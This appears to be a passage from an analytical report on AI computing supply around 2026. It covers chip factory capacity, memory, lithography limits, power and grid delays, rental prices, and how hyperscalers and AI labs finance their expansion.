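For their second estimate, Berg and Ho extrapolate the growth of Nvidia's sales to American customers and get 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States by the end of 2027. They say these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 8-bit speed, the total would be 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. The headline figure is about 500 times the compute used for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of. A run of that size would come about two years earlier than on the existing trend.

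Only a small part of this increase was available when they wrote. They estimated that merging existing resources would multiply the largest project's computing by four or five, equivalent to about a year of normal growth. The later chip estimates imply a similar multiple. If the United States had 9 to 12 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it had five to seven times as many as OpenAI. The rest of the five-hundredfold increase depended mostly on chips that nobody had made yet.

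The United States may have the 27 million chips about a year earlier than Berg and Ho expected, and without a national project. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026. At that rate, the total sold would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 52 million at the end of 2026, including about 37 million in the United States. If installation delays stay the same, 22 to 30 million of those in the United States would be running.

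Taking control of the hardware would still be slow and disruptive. Berg and Ho thought electricity, about 7.4 gigawatts for a single site, would not stop a determined government. They were more worried about time, because a lab has to run increasingly large tests before it can trust a run hundreds of times bigger than any before. A crisis serious enough to justify the project might also cut off the chip supply, especially if it were a war over Taiwan. Their estimate is best treated as what the hardware would allow if the researchers were ready to use it.

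### How long the labs can keep taking a larger share

A lab can benefit from the world's supply of AI computing without using all of it, because it can outbid other users and grow faster than the supply. OpenAI did this in 2025, when its share of the world's working chips rose from about 7% to 11%. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the near future of AI, projected that the leading company would keep doing this. The world's AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share 1.5-fold, so the leader's computing would grow 3.4-fold a year.

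This cannot continue indefinitely, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with OpenAI and Anthropic together. Suppose they start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple their chips each year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

It doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The starting point is realistic, since the medians for the two labs add up to 2.9 million, or 18% to 24% of the working stock at the end of 2025. The growth of the world's stock is less certain. If it slows to 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for quarterly chip sales, the two labs run out of room much sooner:

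| End of year | Share if the world's stock triples | Share if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 32% |
| 2027 | 36% | 51% |
| 2028 | 47% | 82% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100% |
| 2030 | 84% | |

If supply grows faster, the two labs would take longer to reach 80%. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, measured growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate the labs would take about seven years.

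The labs' side of the calculation looks plausible for 2026. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, which, with better chips, would mean roughly fourfold growth in computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms have arranged to support more than 20 gigawatts for the two labs by the end of 2028, about six times what the labs had at the end of 2025.

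Their growth could slow well before they reach 80%. The first chips they take from other users are the ones those users value least, and the price of the rest will rise. Google is also unlikely to hand over the chips that DeepMind needs. Epoch AI points out that the headroom will disappear faster if the other leading labs expand too.

Once a few labs hold most of the world's chips, their computing can grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI estimates that to keep quadrupling the labs' computing, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Progress would continue even if spending stayed constant, because the industry would keep adding chips and labs could train new models with the ones they had.

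Pooling the world's chips would also add less to a leading company's supply if the leading companies already held a larger share. At the end of 2025, all the world's working chips amounted to seven to nine times OpenAI's supply. If OpenAI and Anthropic each held 40% of the total, a government that gave either company every chip in the world would increase that company's supply only 2.5-fold.

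## Chip factories, packaging and memory as the limit in 2026

Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, May 2026) argued that the factories that make AI chips were running out of easy ways to grow. Newman uses "overhang" for resources that already existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT and that the AI industry could take over. Chip makers were producing close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and their factories could switch to new designs quickly, so AI companies did not have to wait for a new industry to develop.

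AI's chip supply can grow by taking a larger share of existing factories' output, but only up to a limit. If AI uses a tenth of the capacity of a certain type of factory, its supply can grow tenfold before anyone has to build another. At 60% it can grow by only two thirds, and at 86% by a sixth. Newman reports a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030, after which computing capacity cannot keep growing at its present rate. Newman expected the shortage to slow AI progress but not stop it, since companies are building new factories and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

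According to the essay, AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. That is probably too high, because the essay also gives a doubling time of seven months, which implies growth of about 170-fold by May 2026. Even so, new factories can explain very little of the growth. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the company's October earnings call. At 9% a year, it would have grown by about 45% over the same period. The rest came from better chips and from production lines that used to make other things, as Newman argues.

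### AI's share of TSMC's leading processes

High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 36% of TSMC's revenue in 2020 and 58% in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. Smartphones' share fell from 46% to 29% over the same period. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% and smartphones 21%, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's earnings call. The high-performance computing category also covers networking chips and ordinary processors, so AI accelerators account for less than 68%.

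The shortage is worst in TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is used to make the newest chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) described computing power as scarce despite years of heavy construction. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to The Decoder, that AI takes just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. If total output stayed constant, AI's supply of these wafers would grow by about 43% in 2027. After that it could grow by at most another 16%, at which point AI would be taking all of the output.

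Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced processor production in 2025. That seems to leave much more room, but the estimate counts the 3- to 5-nanometre processes together, and most AI chips of 2025 used the older processes in that range. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that Apple took the vast majority of 3-nanometre output in 2025. AI companies therefore became the main customers for the 3-nanometre process within about a year.

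A 12% share of all these processes leaves room for an eightfold increase. The total computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues and each chip gets 44% faster annually, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, the industry will need about 1.7 times as many wafers every year. At that rate, it would use up that room in about four years, by 2029, close to the date in Newman's essay.

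The 86% forecast is less certain than it looks, because SemiAnalysis wrote in another article that it expected Nvidia to overtake Apple in 3-nanometre wafers only in the last quarter of 2027. That is hard to reconcile with AI taking 86% of the output over the whole year.

Patel also reports that Google asked TSMC late in 2025 for more capacity to make TPUs. TSMC replied that it had sold out and could add perhaps 5% to 10% for 2026, with more in 2027. Nvidia had placed its orders earlier and more firmly. Google could certainly have paid, so the episode is good evidence of a limit on supply. However, Patel pieced the story together from data on orders and data centres, and admits to not knowing exactly what happened.

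In June, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand had outstripped what the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Chipmaking equipment was also in short supply because its makers lacked components. Wei still expected supply and demand to balance eventually. On a call in October, he said the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). But 박 reports a forecast from the same call that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

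TSMC's assessment deserves more weight than most, even though a seller has reason to overstate demand. The company has expanded cautiously, to its customers' frustration, and would be left with idle factories if it overestimated demand. It also says it took its customers' finances and electricity supply into account, and it sent its own staff to check on American data centres.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity for CoWoS packaging as well as for its two newest chip processes. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that by April the shortage had already spread to production equipment, packaging materials and substrates (the layers that connect a chip to its circuit board). In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported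 that Broadcom had identified two more limits, printed circuit boards and the optical components that carry data as light. A shortage of either can delay a finished product even when there are enough processors.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need ordinary processors to coordinate their work, and these processors are also starting to compete with AI accelerators for factory space. Morgan Stanley estimates that agent systems need one such processor per GPU, compared with one for every twelve GPUs in a chatbot system. TSMC makes many of them on the same lines as AI accelerators, and Patel says it prefers to give capacity to the ordinary processors because it considers their market more stable.

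### How long new factories take

A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. A data centre can take less than a year, and Patel says Amazon has built some in eight months. Chip makers' decisions in 2024 and 2025 therefore largely determine how many chips they can make in 2027.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for the 3-nanometre one. 张 gives the dates for the new factories:

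| 3-nanometre factory | Expected start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second factory) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (additional factory) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second factory) | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, although phones will use part of that. Until the new factories open, it is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, which again moves capacity instead of adding it. Across all processes and packaging, TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October.

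TSMC is increasing its spending, but more slowly than its customers are. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That budget was $60 billion to $64 billion, up from the $52 billion to $56 billion planned in January. Analysts' forecasts for the 2027 budget averaged $75 billion.

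Companies in the rest of the supply chain are similarly cautious. According to The Economist, five hyperscalers planned to invest $677 billion in 2026, up 190% from $234 billion in 2024. About 50 large makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, and networking and cooling equipment planned to invest $223 billion, up only 45% from $153 billion. Chipmaking machines last for years, so suppliers do not need to match their customers' investment dollar for dollar. But a difference this large suggests that they are preparing for much slower growth than the hyperscalers are.

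### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. According to Patel, a wafer yields a third to a quarter as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. So for each extra gigabyte of HBM they make for AI, memory makers must make three or four fewer gigabytes of DRAM for other products.

AI chips could in principle use ordinary DRAM instead, but they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Patel compares how much each kind can deliver through the same 11 to 13 millimetres of a chip's edge. One stack of the latest HBM has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second:

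2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.6 trillion bytes per second

Ordinary DRAM has room for 64 to 128 connections, each carrying about 8 billion bits per second, for a total of 64 to 128 billion bytes per second. HBM is 20 to 40 times as fast. A designer cannot make up the difference by adding more DRAM because space along the chip's edge is limited.

Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI would use a majority of the world's DRAM production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. At that point, giving AI all the memory used in phones, laptops and everything else would increase its supply by only 45%. New factories will not help much before late 2027 or 2028. Patel explains that memory makers lost money in 2023, built no new factories for several years, and resumed building only after prices had risen.

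In April 2026 the three big producers said they had sold most of that year's HBM. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by November SK Hynix had sold out through 2029 and Samsung through 2027. Advance sales alone are weak evidence of scarcity, but prices and profits also suggest it. Patel estimates that DRAM rose from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, which adds around $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. Apple has raised its prices and promised to buy $33 billion of supplies. Parekh puts the memory makers' gross margins at 75% or more, similar to Nvidia's in early 2024.

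High prices also free up memory by discouraging other buyers. Patel's firm expected annual smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, then to between 500 million and 600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be of cheap phones, which contain less memory, so halving phone sales would free much less than half of the memory used in phones. The transfer Newman describes can continue for a while, but each step costs other customers more.

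New producers could eventually ease the memory shortage. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the world's DRAM from 4% to about 10% by the second quarter of 2026. TSMC is reportedly considering making an advanced form of DRAM at Nvidia's request, though volume production could take years.

### Lithography machines as the ceiling for 2030

Patel expects the main limit to move again by 2028 or 2029, from factory buildings to the machines inside them. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print tiny patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost $300 million to $400 million each.

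Patel's calculation starts with the wafers for one gigawatt of data centres filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips. They need about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, each of which goes through an EUV machine about 20 times:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

Another 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time:

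2 million ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.4 machines working for a year

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Chip makers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 a year by 2030. That gives a total of roughly 700:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year

This ceiling assumes that every machine is used for AI, which Patel says will not happen. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. Growing from 20 to 200 gigawatts in four years means 1.8-fold growth a year, or 1.5-fold if AI gets half of the machines. Epoch AI assumed that chips would do about a quarter more work per watt each year, which would raise these rates to 2.2-fold and 1.9-fold in computing power. Both are below the recent rate, and true growth would be lower still because the 20 gigawatts cover only the United States.

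AI companies could afford to pay far more for ASML's machines, since three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion and the data centres they make possible cost about $50 billion. But ASML's thousands of specialised suppliers limit how many it can make. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss, which Patel guesses has fewer than a thousand people working on them. These suppliers have lived through several booms and busts, and few believe that anyone will need 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

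The estimate of 200 gigawatts could be too low. It leaves out improvements to the EUV machines, and ASML plans to double the power of their light source. New DRAM designs could also need far fewer EUV passes per bit, and chip makers could go back to older processes that need little or no EUV. Patel thinks the older processes would work badly because they fit less computing on each chip and moving data between chips is slow. As evidence, Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation. But both generations use essentially the same process, so the comparison shows how much designers can gain without a newer one, and the older factories look more useful than Patel suggests.

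Even if the ceiling is right, it would limit total supply long before it limited one training run. The projections for 2030 put the largest run at 7 or 8 gigawatts, which is 4% of a year's output at the ceiling. If AI got only half of the machines, the run would still need just 8% of AI's share of that output.

### Rents and rationing

According to The Economist, the price of renting an H100 rose by about 30% between November 2025 and April 2026, after years of decline. Patel puts the cost of buying and operating an H100 at about $1.40 an hour if it lasts five years, and the market price in 2024 at about $2 an hour. Each new generation of chips does three or four times as much work for one and a half to two times the price, so Patel estimates that an H100 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 if Nvidia could make as many new chips as people wanted. Instead, some AI labs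 signed contracts of two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour.

Patel says an H100 is more useful now than in 2023 because it can run better models and produce more tokens with them. That explains the demand but not the higher price, because with an unlimited supply of new chips, nobody would pay more for an old one than it costs to do the same work on a new one. The price rise is therefore strong evidence of a shortage. It is weaker evidence of what the typical customer pays, because most large buyers have long contracts. At CoreWeave, more than 98% of capacity is on terms of over three years.

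AI companies have also had to turn customers away. Anthropic's service was down for an average of about 30 minutes a day in April, and the coding site GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant. Amazon had almost sold out of access to its Trainium 2 chips. Anthropic's shortage was partly due to its own caution. Patel says it signed fewer contracts for computing capacity than it might have because it feared bankruptcy, and then grew faster than it had planned. OpenAI had committed to much more capacity and was in a better position, so a shortage at one lab does not prove that every lab was equally short.

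### A model of token supply and demand

In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's chips could produce. They imagined that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters.

A chip answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which mostly takes arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's parameters from memory for each. One fetch can serve many users, so sharing a rack of 72 GPUs makes it more productive. While the chips wait for data for one group of users, they can also do arithmetic for the next. The time for each group is then whichever takes longer, the arithmetic or the movement of data. For *B* users with prompts of 8,000 tokens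 and answers of 1,000, a GB200 rack takes:

the larger of 1.5 × *B* and 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

With fewer than 869 users, moving data takes longer than arithmetic, so each extra user adds to the rack's output. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, and the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second however many users it has. Real racks do worse, so Emberson and Sevilla adjusted the model to fit 111 benchmark tests, which lowered their estimate to about 400,000. At that rate, the 27,000 GB200 racks would produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks would bring the total to 20 billion.

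Longer prompts reduce output sharply. The last column of the table adds the tokens in the prompts to those in the answers.

| Length of prompt, with a 1,000-token answer | Answer tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Emberson and Sevilla compared this with an outside estimate that all AI providers process about 5 billion tokens a second. They concluded that the existing chips could serve all that traffic with a model like Kimi K2.6, except at the longest prompt length. The comparison is probably too strict, because it treats every token as part of an answer. Google's published count, about a quarter of the world total, very likely includes prompts. If the total also includes prompts, the last column applies, and the chips could handle 13 times the traffic even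 with the longest prompts.

Long prompts matter more for possible future demand, because programmers' AI agents often work with very long texts. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as employees at Meta or Apple can, they would together need 200 million to 4 billion answer tokens a second. At the longest prompt length, the chips could produce only 500 million a second.

Supply in the model grows about 3.4-fold a year, in line with total computing power. The memory speed of the world's chips grows faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so arithmetic eventually becomes the limit. Token use at Google and across all providers has grown about tenfold a year. If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to supply will rise 2.9-fold each year. The margin for short prompts is fourfold if all traffic consists of answers, and demand would use it up in about 15 months. A 13-fold margin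 would last almost two and a half years.

The tenfold figure is the weakest part because it counts tokens from small and large models together, so the computing needed to produce them may have grown much more slowly. The supply estimate is also uncertain. It leaves out 60% of the world's AI computing, but it also assumes that no Blackwell chips are used for training or other work. These assumptions help explain how labs could ration their services in the same spring that the world's chips could apparently serve everyone. A lab can serve its customers only with the chips it controls, and it needs many of those for research.

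### Fast growth in spite of the shortages

Broadcom delivered about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You). The new chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled. A few months earlier, Google had reportedly struggled to get factory space for these same chips. The increase suggests that production was not stuck, but one quarter can be misleading when a new model is replacing an old one, and Google may have gained capacity that another customer lost.

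The world total is a better test because transfers between AI companies cancel out. It grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, compared with an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This slowdown could have happened without a new shortage. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025, and when annual additions grow at a steady rate, the growth of the total stock gradually settles to that rate. The additions are still getting much larger. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and grows another 2.6-fold in 2026, the industry added about 13 million in 2025 and will add 32 million in 2026.

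Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company "can ship significantly more" chips but doubted that customers could install them on time, according to CRN. Electricity and buildings may limit some of those customers more than chips do. Tan also said he would raise his forecast if Broadcom could secure more supply, which suggests that chip supply was still a constraint.

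The industry appears to be growing very fast, but rents, memory prices and TSMC's refusals show that buyers want more than factories can make. Newman is right that much of the past growth came from AI taking over existing capacity, which it can do only once, and the dates for new factories suggest that 2027 will be difficult. But production has not yet slowed much, and the firmest limits, in lithography, are several years away.

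A market-wide chip shortage affects the largest training run mainly by making every chip more valuable in other uses. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, around 12 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A company that received all of them could do a much larger training run than any whose compute has been publicly estimated, but it would have to withhold them from customers who are already waiting.

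## Power and capital as limits in 2026

A company that received every TPU Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would still have to power the chips and pay for them. If TPUs do as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200s, 2 million H100-equivalents need about 1.7 gigawatts, more than any single AI site had in mid-2026. At Patel's estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt of finished data centre, that capacity would cost more than $80 billion, compared with the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing that year.

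### How much power the labs have

OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI reports OpenAI's own figures for past years and collects the forecasts. The 2025 figure for Anthropic is an estimate by OpenAI, its rival.

| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 (outside forecasts) | 5–6 GW | 5–6 GW |
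| 2027 (OpenAI's own forecast) | "low double-digit" GW | |

If the forecasts are right, the two labs will together add 6.7 to 8.7 gigawatts in 2026. Patel expected the whole United States to add about 20 gigawatts, so the labs would account for roughly a third to two fifths of that if all their new capacity were built there.

The labs spread this capacity over many sites. The largest site in mid-2026 had about 1.1 gigawatts. According to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026), Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, which will train OpenAI's models, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, as much as 313,000 typical American homes.

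Planned sites are much bigger. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had contracted with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts at a new site called Camellia, according to 金融界's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元 计划斥资超300亿美元建数据中心* (2026), a Chinese report based on a *Wall Street Journal* story. OpenAI is investing $20 billion there. This is an eighth of what 3.2 gigawatts would cost at Patel's rate, so the figure probably leaves out most of the chips. A month later OpenAI leased an entire planned 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

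A lab can make its next training run larger without any of these new sites. The largest run that the independent analyst projected for 2026 needs 0.3 gigawatts. A 1.1-gigawatt site could power a run almost four times as large if its owner stopped everything else there. For now, electricity limits how many things a lab can do at once more than it limits the size of its largest run.

### Waiting for the grid

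Gillett argues that America has enough electricity but cannot connect new plants and data centres fast enough. Before connecting anything large, a grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Operators take applications in the order they arrive, so a valuable project can be stuck behind a less important one. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Mercer (2026) writes in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* that a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the grid infrastructure to supply it can take five to 15.

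AI companies do not always have to wait that long. Gillett's 55 months applies to power plants, and a data centre can buy electricity from plants that are already connected. OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold in the two years after 2023, so its suppliers evidently found sites where power was available sooner. Very large campuses have fewer such options. OpenAI's 3.2 gigawatts in Georgia will arrive between 2028 and 2032, or about 0.6 gigawatts a year if spread evenly. That is far less than the 3 to 4 gigawatts OpenAI is forecast to add in 2026.

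Some operators avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas plant takes less than two years to build, under half the median wait in that queue. But the developer then depends on turbine and transformer manufacturers and on a supply of fuel.

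A customer can also offer to use less power when the grid is under strain. Gillett complains that the present rules do not reward projects willing to cover their own power needs for short periods. OpenAI has offered Georgia reductions of up to 1 gigawatt, nearly a third of the power it has contracted for. Training is better suited to such cuts than inference, because engineers can stop a run and resume it from a saved copy, while users expect an answer at once.

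Local opposition may add to the delays. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Each measure restricts construction in only one area, so a developer can look for land elsewhere. It may then have to apply for a new grid connection, which could delay the project more than the vote itself.

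The votes affected investors sooner. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked them to a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 that week. The Democrats also won control of Congress, and investors expected closer oversight of data centres.

### Whether chips wait for power

The best evidence that chips were waiting for power comes from Microsoft, which in late 2025 had chips in storage that it could not plug in. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its investment forecast for the year by $5 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries". This is weaker evidence that electricity was the limit, because the suppliers may have lacked buildings, grid connections or the chips themselves.

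Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, an unusually direct claim that power limits the size of training runs. Gillett quotes him alongside Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, who have made similar remarks. However, Meta needed only about 27 megawatts for Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, so energy cannot have been the only obstacle.

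Google asked TSMC for more TPUs in late 2025 and could not get them. It would hardly have asked if it had nowhere to put them, which suggests that it was limited by chips rather than power. Rental prices do not show which of the two is scarcer, because a shortage of either new chips or new power raises the value of chips that are already running.

Which resource limits a company depends on what it reserved early enough. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reports from conversations with frontier labs in spring 2026 that some had failed to secure energy, others chips, and others data-centre leases. If both chips and power are this scarce, a sudden increase in the supply of one would help only until the other ran short.

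### Investment catches up with cash flow

The four largest hyperscalers invested just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald notes that this was also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers' capital expenditure is growing about 70% a year. At that rate, the four would have spent about $425 billion in 2025 and would spend $720 billion in 2026, close to their own forecasts.

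| Forecast of 2026 capital expenditure | Made in January | Made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected slightly more, $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Fitzgerald also thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, because the companies have told investors to expect large increases.

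These sums now take most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, according to Epoch AI. That leaves little cash for further investment. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after investing, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

The big technology companies will probably have to borrow to invest $1 trillion in 2027. They invested roughly $650 billion in the year to September 2026, which left $62 billion of the cash from their operations. If their operations brought in no more cash than before, investing another $350 billion would leave them almost $300 billion short. The shortfall should be smaller because their businesses are growing. Amazon, for instance, expects its cloud division to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and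 2028.

Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). That would cover the shortfall, if investors are willing to buy that much.

Some of the obligations do not appear as capital expenditure. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and has another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that have not yet begun. Meta is paying a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029. Other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion, so even a company as rich as Meta relies on outside money for part of its expansion.

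### The labs borrow on other companies' credit

The labs are much less able to pay for their own expansion. OpenAI's $50 billion computing bill for 2026 is about three times what it spent in 2025. The company is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its long-term target for computing spending rose from $600 billion, the figure it gave investors in February, to $856 billion by July, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

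Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17 billion. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. This comparison overstates the burden because revenue grew 47% in that quarter alone, but Anthropic can meet the commitments only if rapid growth continues. At the end of September, it had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

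Lenders will put up tens of billions of dollars for a young company if a safer one guarantees the debt. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a special-purpose company that bought Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The leasing company owes about $35 billion, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that. Anthropic's chip supply therefore depends partly on how much lenders trust Broadcom, which profits from each TPU Google orders.

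Contracts differ in how firmly they bind the two sides. Anthropic has contracted for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus for 20 years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. By contrast, either company can cancel Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore take back a large amount of computing capacity in about the time a training run lasts.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

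AI share prices had been swinging for months because investors feared that expensive borrowing would slow data centre construction, according to Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026). The worst day was 5 November, when the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in market value.

Bond prices show which borrowers worried investors most. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays compared with a very safe one, and investors measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) gives the results of a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds:

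| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 178 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |

Oracle is a large cloud company, but its debts are far higher than the cash it generates. Data-centre projects are risky because developers pay for land and equipment long before they collect any rent.

A rise of 118 basis points is not enough to make most projects unprofitable. A gigawatt of GB200s equals about 1.2 million H100s. If customers rented all of them at the usual price, they would bring in:

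1.2 million × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $21 billion a year

If the owner borrowed the whole $50 billion that Patel estimates for a gigawatt, an extra 1.18% in interest would cost $0.6 billion a year, less than 3% of that revenue. Weaker companies face much higher rates. CoreWeave has about $50 billion of debt and a bond that yields around 15%, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). At 15%, interest on the same gigawatt would be $7.5 billion a year, more than a third of its revenue, and the owner would still have to pay for electricity and replacement chips.

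A refusal to lend does more damage than a higher interest rate. Banking sources told Reuters in November that some lenders had, within days, become reluctant to lend, even on deals backed by Google or Anthropic. Some banks and funds already had as much AI debt as they wanted. At JPMorgan, the loan category that includes data centres had grown from 8% to 12% of commercial property lending in three years.

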